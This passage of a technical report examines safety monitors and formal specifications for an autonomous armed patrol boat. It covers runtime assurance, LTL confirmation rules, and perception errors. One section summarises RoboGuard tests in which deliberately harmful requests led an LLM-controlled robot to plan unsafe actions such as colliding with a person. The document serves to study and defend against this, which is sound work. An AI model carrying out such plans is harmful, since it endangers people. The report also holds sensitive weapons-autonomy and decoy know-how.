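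Engineers have used other tools on real aircraft. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a hardware monitor on super-ARTIS, a German research drone, and cites R2U2, a tool that its developers applied to security threats against uncrewed aircraft. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports on work with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. The monitored rules stayed stable during development, but engineers had to connect the monitor separately to each setting, from log analysis to test flights.

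ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is a published aviation practice for this kind of design. It applies to any "complex function", meaning software or hardware that hasn't been through aviation's accepted design checks. The function is surrounded by four trusted components: an input manager that tests incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. In the patrol boat example, the edge of the fishing zone would be the "predefined bound" and the stopping distance would set the "trigger threshold". If the boat crossed the bound, that would count as a failure of the runtime assurance under F3269, whatever the complex function had done.

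F3269 covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can respond to. The practice allows a person to act as the recovery function, but a remote operator can't do so after losing the radio link. It applies to aircraft, so a boat's designers could borrow its structure but couldn't cite it as a maritime approval.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows that runtime assurance can work in military service. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. When the path is about to meet the ground, the software rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000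 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

The system's top requirement was to do no harm, followed by not interfering and then preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Researchers therefore measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because one page is newer. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*,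 Weber (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but counts of saves can't confirm this because they omit the crashes it failed to prevent.

The precedent suits the fishing zone fairly well, since both tasks compare a position with a boundary on a map. It suits the rest of the patrol less well, because Auto GCAS deals with terrain, which stays still, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. An F-16 also has a pilot, which is why the designers could forbid Auto GCAS from activating when a supporting sensor fails. If the patrol boat's monitor shut down in the same way, nobody aboard could take over.

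### Checking a language model's plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which applies runtime checks to a robot whose plans come from a language model. RoboGuard starts with general rules in English, such as "do not harm humans", and a map of nearby places and objects that the robot updates as it moves. A separate language model, which never receives the user's words, turns the rules and the map into LTL formulas. If the map showed swimmers in cell 12, this model might write "never go to cell 12". Conventional software then checks the planner's proposed actions against an automaton built from those formulas.

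If RoboGuard accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Ravichandran and colleagues say that when RoboGuard rejects a plan, it still follows the user's wishes as closely as safety allows. However, their published algorithm just replaces the rejected plan with the safety formula, which a boat could satisfy by staying at its berth.

In tests with deliberately harmful requests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation and from 100% to 0% on a wheeled robot, without blocking any safe task. Both the planner and the guardrail used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The guardrail needed only one query to the model per check, but three times as many unsafe plans got through when the model didn't reason through each rule before writing a formula.

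Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for instance when the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The language model in RoboGuard's trusted layer can therefore mistranslate a rule, whereas engineers can verify a Simplex monitor before departure. For the patrol boat, engineers could write the fishing-zone rule by hand and leave only unforeseen hazards to a system like RoboGuard.

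### Jamming and lost links

Every calculation about the fishing zone depends on the boat's position, which an enemy can hide by jamming satellite signals or falsify by sending counterfeit ones. The input manager in F3269 offers some protection by comparing independent measurements. If satellite readings put the boat 40 metres further on after one second, but its speed log shows 6.2 metres a second, the software can reject the satellite position. A gradual shift is harder to detect, because an error that grew by 0.2 metres a second would look like a weak current. After 25 minutes the error would reach 300 metres, and the monitor would start braking when the boat was already more than 100 metres inside the zone.

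Without satellite signals, the boat can estimate its position from speed and heading, but the uncertainty grows. An unknown current of half a knot adds 154 metres of error every ten minutes. After an hour, a cautious monitor would have to keep the boat about 1,100 metres from the zone, which could rule out much of the search in a narrow strait.

Commanders have to decide before departure where the boat should go if it loses its radio link. The method that Hobbs and colleagues describe needs a backup set, a group of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Holding position in open water usually provides one in peacetime, but in wartime a stationary boat is easy to hit or capture. A boat that sails home may pass enemy positions and reveal its base, and one that continues its search remains useful but can't be recalled. Runtime assurance can still enforce limits such as the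 edge of the fishing zone, but it can't guarantee that the boat will be safe. Commanders therefore have to choose which danger they prefer, and their choice may change with the boat's position during the patrol. For example, the boat might go home if it is near the berth, but move to a quieter area and wait if it is deep in the strait.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose a ferry crosses the boat's bow and the only clear water lies inside the fishing zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it would avoid the ferry and enter the zone. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

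### A wrong place and a wrong target

The boat's position is comparatively easy to monitor because several instruments can measure it independently. The boat can compare its satellite position with radar echoes from the coast and with the charted depth. But the main evidence that a contact is a landing craft may be the label from the boat's own detector. If the detector labels a ferry "landing craft", a monitor that reads the same label will not detect the error.

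RoboGuard has a similar weakness, because it needs an accurate map of the robot's surroundings. In one trial, Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a rule and stopped the approach. It would not have generated that rule if the robot had never recognised the person.

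A monitor can still block some wrong engagements. It can check that the officer confirmed this contact, that the confirmation is recent and that the contact isn't in a protected area. It can also compare the contact's label with other evidence. A contact that broadcasts a ferry's identity and keeps to the ferry timetable should raise doubt, though ships can broadcast false identities. When the evidence conflicts, the monitor can withhold fire and prompt the officer to reconfirm, which is simpler than finding a safe place for the boat. If the officer has confirmed the ferry by mistake and no other evidence contradicts the label, the monitor can't detect the mistake.

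## Can a verified specification encode the wrong order?

Model checkers, synthesis tools and runtime monitors all compare the boat's behaviour with a formula, which engineers call verification. These tools have no access to the officer's intentions, so they can prove that the boat obeys a formula even when the formula is wrong. Checking that the formula expresses what the officer wanted is called validation, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) describe it as an inherently human task in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*.

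### One confirmation, two targets

The earlier LTL formula for "engage nothing until I confirm it" has one proposition for engagement and one for confirmation:

```
A:   (¬engage U confirm) ∨ G ¬engage
```

Formula A is a fair rendering of "no engagement until confirmation". But the officer meant that each contact needs its own confirmation, which for two contacts is:

```
B:   ((¬engage1 U confirm1) ∨ G ¬engage1)
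   ∧ ((¬engage2 U confirm2) ∨ G ¬engage2)
```

To test both formulas on one log, let "engage" be true whenever the boat engages either contact, and "confirm" whenever the officer confirms either. Suppose that contact 1 is a landing craft and contact 2 is a car ferry:

| Time | Event | True propositions in A | True propositions in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:10 | The detector finds both contacts | None | None |
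| 15:20 | The officer confirms contact 1 | confirm | confirm1 |
| 15:22 | The boat engages contact 1 | engage | engage1 |
| 15:40 | The boat engages contact 2 | engage | engage2 |

Formula A accepts this log because the boat engaged nothing before 15:20 and A requires nothing afterwards, however many more contacts the boat engages. Formula B rejects the log because the officer never confirmed contact 2. If the specification contained A, a model checker could certify software that behaves this way, and a monitor enforcing A would let the boat fire on the ferry.

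Even B may be too loose. After one confirmation, the boat could engage contact 1 again at 17:00, when its crew might have surrendered. If each engagement takes up one line of the log, a further rule for each contact closes this gap by requiring a new confirmation after every engagement:

```
G (engage1 → X ((¬engage1 U confirm1) ∨ G ¬engage1))
```

B also accepts a log in which engagement and confirmation fall on the same line. If the log has one line per minute, the boat could fire five seconds into the minute and the officer could confirm 45 seconds later. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding engagement on the same line as the confirmation.

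### Strong and weak "until"

Formula A uses a weak "until", which allows a patrol without confirmation. Its first half, ¬engage U confirm, would on its own require a confirmation at some point, because U is the strong "until" of LTL.

The effect of choosing the strong version depends on the software that receives it. A synthesis tool that treats confirmation as the officer's move would report the order as unrealisable, because nothing the boat does can force the officer to confirm. A planner that treats confirmation as one of its own steps might schedule it for 15:00, which would turn a restriction on firing into a goal of getting permission to fire.

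The English word "until" has another ambiguity. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". The second suggests that the motor stops on arrival. In LTL, x U y never requires x to become false. Someone who thinks it does would read ¬engage U confirm as an instruction to open fire at the moment of confirmation.

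### Five kinds of fault

The confirmation error is a fault of scope, since the rule covers the wrong set of contacts. The patrol order could go wrong in at least four other ways:

| Fault | Example | What the formula accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | One confirmation covers every contact | Firing on the ferry at 15:40 |
| Missing deadline | "Report any landing craft" has no time limit | A report sent after the troops are ashore |
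| Trigger that never occurs | The rule uses "landing_craft", but the detector sets "landing_ship" | A patrol that reports nothing |
| Unstated background rule | The order doesn't mention people in the water | Sailing past a sinking fishing boat |
| Mistaken order | The officer names last week's fishing zone | Sailing through today's zone |

A formula can also leave part of the timeline unconstrained. Suppose an officer orders the boat to fire exactly one warning shot, and the translator writes F (shot ∧ X G ¬shot). This formula requires a shot with none after it, but allows any number before it. The correct formula is ¬shot U (shot ∧ X G ¬shot). In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked people to write a formula for "Red is on exactly once" for a panel of coloured lights. Fourteen people made this mistake, some of them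 at a specialist symposium on temporal logic.

A trigger that never occurs is dangerous because "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. If the rule uses the wrong name for its trigger, the boat could pass an invasion fleet without violating the rule.

Background rules are missing from the specification because people rarely state them in orders. A human coxswain, for example, already knows the collision regulations and the duty to help people in distress. A model checker looks only for violations of the rules it receives, so it can't produce a counterexample for a rule that nobody wrote.

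A perfect translation of a mistaken order preserves the mistake. A coxswain who had read that morning's notice about the fishing zone might query the order, but a translator without the notice has no reason to. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Someone could find the first three faults by comparing the formula with the order and the boat's vocabulary, but finding the last two requires outside knowledge.

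### Can people see what a formula permits?

The officer's approval protects against these faults only if the officer can work out what the specification permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this ability at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). Their 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software.

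Participants saw a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team, whose opponents never moved. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases, which showed the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

Participants' average accuracy was 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

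Participants also tended to err in the dangerous direction. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An officer who checked formula A this way would imagine the boat waiting for confirmation, engaging the landing craft and going home, and would then approve the formula.

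Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28, where 1 would be perfect), and the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

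In a follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, 55 people played a similar game with longer specifications written partly in English. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The average was 65%, which is better than chance, but the researchers consider it too low for most operational uses. Formal-methods experience made no significant difference, though only seven participants claimed much of it. Confidence didn't predict success either.

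These experiments used an abstract game, and most participants were new to the logic. Officers know their missions far better and have stronger reasons to be careful. Still, the specifications were simpler than those for a real patrol, and the participants knew exactly what counted as winning.

### What people misunderstand

Studies of people with some training in LTL give a more favourable picture. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to describe formulas in English, write formulas from English, and judge whether particular logs satisfied a formula. The later surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 further answers and added LTLf. The percentages of wrong answers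 were:

| Group | Describing a formula (%) | Writing a formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |
| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 48 | 66 |
| The same course after the lecture, 2022 | 39 | 63 |
| Computer science students taught LTL and LTLf, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| Computer science students taught LTL and LTLf, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
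| Symposium on finite-trace logic, 2023 | 20 | 34 |

The groups answered different selections of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than describing them. This somewhat supports a design in which software writes the formula and a person reviews it.

The review would still miss mistakes. About half of the logic students in 2021, nine of the eleven in 2022, and two of the researchers read the strong "until" as if it were the weak one. A reviewer with this misconception would approve ¬engage U confirm as the officer's rule without noticing that it requires a confirmation to eventually happen.

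Training can help considerably. After a lecture on LTL, the 2023 computer science students got 92% of the answers right on a homework version of the earlier survey. However, describing a formula is easier than validating it. A person can correctly paraphrase A as "no engagement until confirmation" without thinking of the ferry. Siu and colleagues tested the harder skill of predicting everything a formula allows.

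### Reading the formula back

One remedy is to translate the formula into plain English and ask the officer to approve it. The closest test of this is Siu and colleagues' study of an English text format. Participants preferred it to the formulas and the trees, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

A read-back fails if it repeats the officer's ambiguity. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing whether they understand it. "The boat will engage nothing until you confirm" has the same weakness, since it describes both A and B. A more useful read-back of A would state the consequence: "After you confirm one contact, the boat may engage any contact." For software to do this, someone has to list such consequences in advance for each type of rule.

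Other systems tell the operator whether an order is feasible. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes software that translates a command into STL, filters out the parts the vehicle can't achieve and explains the problem to the operator. This would help with an impossible deadline, but it wouldn't expose A. A rule that permits too much is easier to satisfy than the right one, so a feasibility check is less likely to reject it.

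### Asking about contrasting logs

Comparing two formulas is easier for a computer than for a person. Prasad and colleagues apply this in PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout). A language model generates several formulas, and a program adds variants based on known misconceptions. For each pair, the program finds logs that one formula accepts and the other rejects. A person judges whether each log is acceptable, and the software eliminates candidates until one remains. If none rem

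ains, it reports a problem.

For the patrol boat, the program would show the officer the log from 15:10 to 15:40 and ask whether it is acceptable. The officer would presumably say no, which would eliminate A. This seems the most promising way to expose the confirmation error, because it shows the officer the dangerous case without requiring them to read logic or think of the ferry unprompted.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. The median number of judgements was 8 with three candidate formulas, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. If each of the patrol order's five clauses had three candidates, the officer might have to judge about 40 logs, which would take nearly seven minutes at ten seconds each.

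The method can find only differences that its candidates and vocabulary can express. If every candidate has a single "confirm" and a single "engage", the log will show one confirmation and two engagements, but not that the second target was a ferry. The officer might accept it as two shots at the same landing craft. The program therefore needs numbered contacts so that the officer can tell whether both engagements were against the same target.

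*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) also learns formulas through questions that separate the remaining possibilities. It assumes a limit on the size of the correct formula, and leaves tests with human users and mistaken answers to future work. A mistaken answer could eliminate the correct formula, for example if a tired officer accepts the wrong log.

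### Playing back a mission

Simulation playback shows the boat carrying out its plan on a chart. It is good at revealing location errors, such as a fishing zone in the wrong position. But each playback shows only one mission, and A and B would look identical in a mission with a single landing craft and a prompt confirmation, which might be typical.

Hurley and colleagues tested a more demanding version of this idea. Two of their three groups had to construct example routes before judging a specification. They had to supply three winning routes that satisfied it to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. One group received feedback when a route broke the specification.

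| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62 | 20 |
| Examples without feedback | 66 | 36 |
| Examples with feedback | 67 | 40 |

The examples roughly doubled the time taken, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Among the invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied the specification. Finding such routes may have reassured people that the specification was safe.

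A better playback would search for missions that obey the formula but defeat its purpose. One participant said they imagined the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate routes that barely satisfy an STL formula, such as one that comes within a metre of the permitted distance from the fishing zone. This would help check distances but not confirmation. If "engage" and "confirm" are flags worth 1 or −1, every log that satisfies A scores the same on that rule, so low robustness doesn't distinguish the attack on the ferry from the other logs.

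### Checking for rules that never apply

A vacuity check looks for rules that the boat satisfies only because their trigger never occurs. For G (found → F report), the software replaces "F report" with "false". The result is equivalent to G ¬found, "the boat never finds a landing craft". If the model checker can also prove this stronger formula, the reporting rule never applies in the model, and an engineer should find out why.

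This check exposes the mismatch between "landing_craft" and "landing_ship" if the engineers build the model from the names the detector uses. If the model lets "landing_craft" become true at any time, the check passes and the error remains.

For the confirmation rule, replacing "confirm" with "false" in A leaves G ¬engage. If the planned patrol contains no firing command, the model checker can prove this formula, and the check flags a safe boat. The check passes if the boat can engage after confirmation, even though one confirmation still covers every contact. Greenman and colleagues point out more generally that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

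### Writing the rules in advance

Before any mission, experts can write the rules that would be most dangerous to get wrong. Engineers might build formula B into the weapon-control software, test it on logs such as the one with the ferry, and prevent any order from loosening it. The translator would no longer have to interpret "until I confirm it" correctly. Standing rules could also cover collisions and people in distress, which officers seldom mention.

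Experts make mistakes too, as the survey results show, but they can review a standing rule for months and correct it once for every boat. But they can't foresee every order. Schön and colleagues built a catalogue of patterns for a robot that visits places and picks up objects. Four of the reference formulas fell outside its range, including one that forbids picking up a certain bottle at a certain house. Their system passes uncovered formulas to a more general translator. A patrol catalogue might similarly lack a pattern for "never use the radar in the strait". For weapons, a designer could have the boat reject uncovered orders instead of passing them to a general translator.

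A translator can also choose the wrong pattern. Schön and colleagues' one-pass translator scored 79.1% on 452 pairs of sentences and formulas that were not used to design the catalogue. A standing rule avoids this problem only if it applies without the translator having to select it.

Strict rules can create problems. If six landing craft approach together, B requires six confirmations, and a hurried officer may confirm them all without looking carefully. Permission for a named group would be quicker, but someone would have to specify which contacts belong to it and whether a seventh may join later.

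### Does time pressure defeat the remedies?

No known experiment has tested how well officers check temporal-logic orders in combat. The nearest evidence comes from a symposium on finite-trace logic, where Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave the attending specialists 15 minutes to complete a survey. Only ten finished in that time, and others finished later. The specialists made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote, compared with 21% and 25% for two student groups who answered as homework. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may have rushed, but the students had also just had lectures on the subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

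The remedies differ in how much of the officer's time and attention they take during an operation. Vacuity checks take none unless they raise an alarm, and standing rules take none during translation because experts have already reviewed them. Read-back takes seconds but tends to repeat the order's ambiguity, while contrasting logs and playback take minutes and careful attention. It would be sensible to settle the rules on engagement before departure and use the officer's limited time for details that change with each order, such as the position of the fishing zone. The officer could check those details on a chart without reading formal logic.

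### The case for a written formula

Defenders of the translator design reply that people can at least inspect and correct a written formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* takes this view, and has users inspect the translation and the places it refers to in order to check whether they express the user's task. The experiments give little reason to trust an officer's unaided inspection of a formula. But they don't rule out inspection by software, and PICK depends on programs to compare formulas and generate logs that distinguish between them.

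Reproducibility is a stronger argument. If the boat fires on the ferry, investigators can check the recorded log against A and show that the rule permitted the attack. They can replace A with B, confirm that B rejects the same log, and test B on records of earlier patrols. They can also check whether other boats use the same formula. This requires the navy to keep the exact formula each boat used, because giving the original order to the language model again might produce a different one.

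Exact repetition also spreads mistakes. If a navy installs A as a standing rule across a fleet, every boat will have the same gap, and an enemy who discovers it could exploit it repeatedly. Engineers can correct the rule on every boat once they know about the fault, but it may go unnoticed until an officer sees a boat fire on a ferry.

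## What do proofs assume about learned perception?

The rule "report any landing craft" became G (found → F report). A proof about this formula assumes a log in which "found" is already true or false on every line. On the patrol boat, a neural network supplies that value, so "found" is a perception predicate, a proposition whose truth value comes from a learned detector.

### The labelling function

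A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) writes it as L: Q → 2^AP, where Q is the set of states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. If the boat is at its berth with nothing in view, L returns {home}. Each line of the mission's log is one such set.

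In a model, L is correct by definition because an engineer writes it. At sea, software must estimate the labels from sensor readings. For "home", it compares the boat's position with the berth's. For "found", a detector draws boxes around objects in each camera image and gives each box a class and a score between 0 and 1. The software sets "found" to true if any "landing craft" box scores above a threshold, such as 0.5.

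A second proposition makes the gap visible. Let "craft" be true whenever a landing craft is really within camera range:

```
What the officer wants:            G (craft → F report)
What engineers can prove:          G (found → F report)
What they need to connect the two: G (craft → F found)
```

The third line is a claim about the detector. No program on the boat can check it directly, because the boat's only information about "craft" comes from its sensors. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that correctness guarantees of this kind rely heavily on perception being perfect. The same assumption is common in the neighbouring field of reward machines, which are automata that track a learning robot's progress through a task. According to *Reward Machines for Deep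 RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the vast majority of work on them ignores errors in the labelling function.

### Five landing craft among a thousand vessels

Suppose that 1,000 vessels pass through the strait in a month and 5 of them are landing craft. The detector recognises 95% of landing craft and wrongly gives that label to 2% of other vessels. On average, the result is:

| | Landing craft | Other vessels | Total |
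|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.75 | 19.9 | 24.65 |
| Not reported | 0.25 | 975.1 | 975.35 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Only 4.75 of the 24.65 reports, or 19%, concern a real landing craft. The detector classifies about 98% of all vessels correctly, but other vessels are so common that its false alarms outnumber its true sightings. All the reports, including the false ones, satisfy the formula because each follows a moment when "found" was true.

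The share of correct reports depends on the traffic as well as the detector. If 100 of the 1,000 vessels were landing craft, the same detector would produce 95 true reports and 18 false ones, so 84% of its reports would be correct. An exercise with many landing craft will therefore make the system look much more reliable than it is on a quiet patrol.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. If it cut false alarms to 0.2% and detection to 80%, the boat would send about four true reports and two false ones, but would miss one landing craft in five. Badithela and colleagues conclude from their own example, a car that must stop for pedestrians but not for other objects, that designers cannot satisfy every requirement by minimising only one kind of error.

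The officer's confirmation removes some of the false alarms. If the officer accepts every true report and rejects 90% of the false ones, the officer will have confirmed about five landing craft and two other vessels. The boat could then engage the two wrong vessels without breaking the order "engage nothing until I confirm it".

### Why more frames may not help

A camera takes many images of each vessel, so an obvious remedy is to require agreement among several. Suppose the boat reports a vessel only if at least two of three frames label it a landing craft. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of a false report would fall from 2% to

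3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

But a car ferry with a bow ramp looks like a landing craft in every frame. The benefit of voting depends on how many errors persist in this way:

| Rule and type of error | True reports | False reports | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19 |
| Two of three frames, all errors independent | 4.96 | 1.2 | 81 |
| Two of three frames, three-quarters of false alarms persistent | 4.96 | 15.0 | 25 |
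| Two of three frames, all errors identical | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19 |

Real detectors make both kinds of error. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector misses in one frame but finds in the frames before and after. Voting would correct these misses. However, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) rejects the standard assumption that detections are independent over time, because detections at nearby moments are "highly correlated".

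Some of the correlation comes from the type of object. *DASH* (2025) used the detector OWLv2 and found that most of the detector's errors came from a few categories. For "car", for example, OWLv2 left out trucks and vans. Some of the correlation also comes from the object's position in the image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) pasted objects into street scenes and found that misses by the detector Grounding DINO clustered in particular areas, such as the lower right corner of one scene.

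An enemy can produce persistent errors deliberately. A barge with a plywood ramp is a decoy in every frame, and netting over a landing craft hides its outline as long as it stays in place. Fog also affects every frame. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) describes a typical filter that discards any detection lasting fewer than five frames. At ten frames a second, the decoy barge would pass this filter after half a second. Adding a thermal camera or a view from another angle offers better protection than adding frames, as long as the decoy doesn't fool both sensors.

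### Four ways to include perception in the guarantee

Researchers have tried to replace the assumption of perfect labels with something weaker. For the patrol boat, the four main approaches would lead to statements like these:

| Approach | What engineers could claim |
|---|---|
| Probabilities on labels or maps | The boat satisfies the order with a probability of at least 90% |
| Conformal prediction | In 90% of patrols like those used for calibration, every contact's list of possible classes includes the right one |
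| Perception contract | The boat stays out of the zone as long as its perception errors remain within stated bounds |
| Logic over detector output | The detector's output met a set of consistency rules during this period |

### Probabilities on labels and maps

Badithela and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian on a sidewalk and must stop one cell short. In each frame, the classifier labels the pedestrian as a pedestrian with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car slows down after either of the first two labels and speeds up after the third.

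The researchers combine these probabilities with the controller's responses in a Markov chain, a model in which each move has a known probability. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the car satisfies its LTL rules. A car that starts at the top speed of ten cells per step can stop in time only if the classifier answers "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row and then "pedestrian". The probability is

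(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints 0.895, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point. The same controller provably always stops when the labels are perfect, but with imperfect labels the probability that it stops falls to about 9%.

Multiplying the per-frame probabilities treats the errors in different frames as independent. If the classifier instead gave the same label in every frame, the car would stop in 10 cases out of 15, or 67%. Assuming independence makes the car look worse than it is here, but it made the boat look better in the voting example. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are correlated can't tell whether the calculated probability is too high or too low.

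*Pacti* (2023) describes software that works in the opposite direction, from the required probability of satisfying the formula to how often the detector must recognise each class. Engineers can check on a test set whether the detector meets those rates. Both methods would fail against camouflage, because the rates measured on the test set would no longer apply.

Other planners attach probabilities to a map. In *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020), a drone with a noisy camera delivers supplies to people and vehicles whose positions and classes are uncertain. Each atomic proposition includes a required probability. For the patrol boat, one might be "the boat is at least 95% likely to be more than 200 metres from any fishing vessel". The software updates the map and the plan as new images arrive. The method assumes that landmarks stay still, which would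 exclude most of the vessels in the strait.

Planning over every combination of uncertain propositions also takes a lot of computation. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the standard model for planning with incomplete observations grows exponentially in this case. Labelling errors compound across contacts, as grounding errors do across the phrases of an order.

### Conformal bounds on a map

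The map probabilities may be wrong. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) correct them with conformal prediction, the method that ConformalNL2LTL applies to formulas. Their simulated ground robot had to cross an area containing a person, a car, a truck and nine trees while keeping four metres from the person but only half a metre from a tree.

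For each of 50 calibration areas, the researchers recorded the lowest probability the map gave to the true label of any square along ten paths. They used these 50 values to set a cut-off. In a new area, each square receives every label whose probability exceeds the cut-off, and the planner acts on the label that requires the greatest distance. If a square might contain a tree or a person, the robot stays four metres away. If no path satisfies all the distances, the robot explores until it can rule out some labels.

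The researchers compared three planners in 61 new areas. The first two had a target of 90%:

| Planner | Runs in which the map's labels always included the true ones (%) | Missions completed safely (%) | Average path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal label sets | 90.2 | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Label sets based on the map's own probabilities | 41.7 | 76.7 | 66.1 |
| Most likely label only | 10.2 | 65.6 | 48.9 |

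The third planner treats "found" most like the patrol boat does, and it failed about one mission in three. Most failures of the two simpler planners involved partly hidden objects, such as a person behind trees whom the map labelled a tree.

The conformal guarantee assumes that new areas come from the same source as the calibration areas. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, the share of runs with correct label sets fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. The share of safe missions fell only to 93.4%, probably because many wrong labels were on squares far from the robot's path. Moving from a peacetime strait to a defended one would be a much larger change than those tested.

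The guarantee also excludes objects that produce no sensor reading, which the map treats as free space. A well-hidden landing craft could be one of these. People also react to robots. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that a new robot plan changes how pedestrians move, which breaks a guarantee calibrated on their earlier movements. An enemy watching the patrol boat has much stronger reasons than a pedestrian to change behaviour.

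The cautious label is also harder to choose for a warship than for a robot among trees. Suppose a contact's set of possible labels is {ferry, landing craft}. A cautious engagement rule would treat the contact as a ferry. The officer would probably still want a possible landing craft reported, but then every doubtful ferry would add a false alarm. The planner would therefore need a separate policy for each clause.

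### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which outputs a perception system may produce in each true state. For the patrol boat, it might allow the camera software to report any distance between 250 and 350 metres when a fishing vessel is 300 metres away. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two properties of a contract. Conformance means that the real system's outputs always stay within the permitted range. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every output in that range. Engineers can prove correctness with conventional methods, but they can usually only test conformance when the perception system is a complicated neural network.

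During a mission, the software has the output but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their method works out every true state that could have produced a reported distance, then steers as though the riskiest one were true. If the camera software reports 300 metres and the true distance could be anything from 250 to 350, the boat behaves as though the distance were 250.

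They tested this on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and avoid the vehicle ahead. Three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios:

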